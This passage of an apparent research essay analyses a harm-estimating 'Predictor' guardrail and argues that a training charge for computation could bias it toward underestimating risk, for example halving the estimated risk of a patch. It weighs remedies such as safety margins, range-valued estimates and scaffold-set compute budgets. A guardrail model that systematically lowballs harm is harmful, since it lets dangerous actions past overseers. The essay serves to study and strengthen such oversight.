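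Their case for a small *C* is that nothing in training pushes towards the dangerous Predictors. A compute charge pushes towards low estimates of harm, which dangerous Predictors also give, though it doesn't push towards harm itself. They acknowledge that their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare weakens if the harmful errors hardly change the training loss. Under a squared-error score, halving the estimated risk of the patch is such an error, and a compute charge would make that error improve the overall score.

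They suggest testing whether, among Predictors with similar loss, anything visible to the training process predicts which ones are dangerous. For a system trained with a charge for computation, an obvious candidate would be the average computation spent on questions about harm. Without such a test, their argument that coordinated errors are rare doesn't carry over to a Predictor trained with a charge.

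### How much of the bias the design can absorb

The penalty on computation favors answers that take less computation, whatever their effect on the world. It would not teach a Predictor to tell different lies to different people or to hide a plan from its operators, but it can bias the network's estimates without making the network an agent. This is reassuring about harms that require elaborate deception, but less so about harms that need only a steady underestimate of risk.

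The direction of the bias also depends on the stopping rule. If the scaffold could block an action immediately on a high estimate but always averaged before allowing one, the penalty on computation would push borderline estimates up, and the resulting errors would be false alarms. But most actions are harmless, so most queries would still need averaging and the rule would save little computation.

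Bengio and colleagues show that a decision based on the Predictor's estimate agrees with the posterior if the estimate clears the threshold by a safety margin larger than its possible error. They expect the error, and so the necessary margin, to shrink as computation grows, but an error that the objective rewards would not shrink. In the patch example, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 after training would block the patch even at the false increase of 0.69, but after retraining the error would shift with the new threshold.

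The design also calls for abstaining when uncertainty is large. The 2025 proposal would put a confidence interval around the harm estimate and use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. This helps when the interval accurately reflects the uncertainty, but a wrong estimate can come with a narrow interval if the same training influenced both. The interval therefore has to come from a separate check, such as averaging on a random sample of queries.

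Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests reporting a range of probabilities and comparing its upper end with the threshold, so that the guardrail can allow an action, abstain or defer the decision. For a range of 0.001 to 0.005, the patch's increase would be at most 1.61, and the guardrail would not allow it.

The most direct solution is to let the scaffold set the compute budget. The 2026 requirements already include explicit, audited criteria for every selection step outside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues do not list choosing the amount of computation among their examples, but it fits the description. The scaffold could draw the same number of samples for every question about harm, or more for patches that touch essential services. The Predictor's confidence would then have no effect on the amount of computation.

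Heitzig similarly divides the work for questions whose answers change the outcome. A search outside the network picks the report, so training can grade the network on accuracy alone, as long as no gradient passes back through the search's choice. If a scaffold sets the compute budget and its costs appear anywhere in training, training must also block gradients through the scaffold's choice of budget, as with the remedies for other early-exit systems.

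The disadvantage of averaging on every action is the computation spent on harmless ones. If averaging takes 20 times as much computation as a direct estimate, and 95% of actions are clearly safe, averaging on every action takes about ten times as much as averaging only on the doubtful 5%. Operators could reduce this after training by using the Predictor's estimate to choose when to average, but they would then have to measure how often this wrongly skips averaging.
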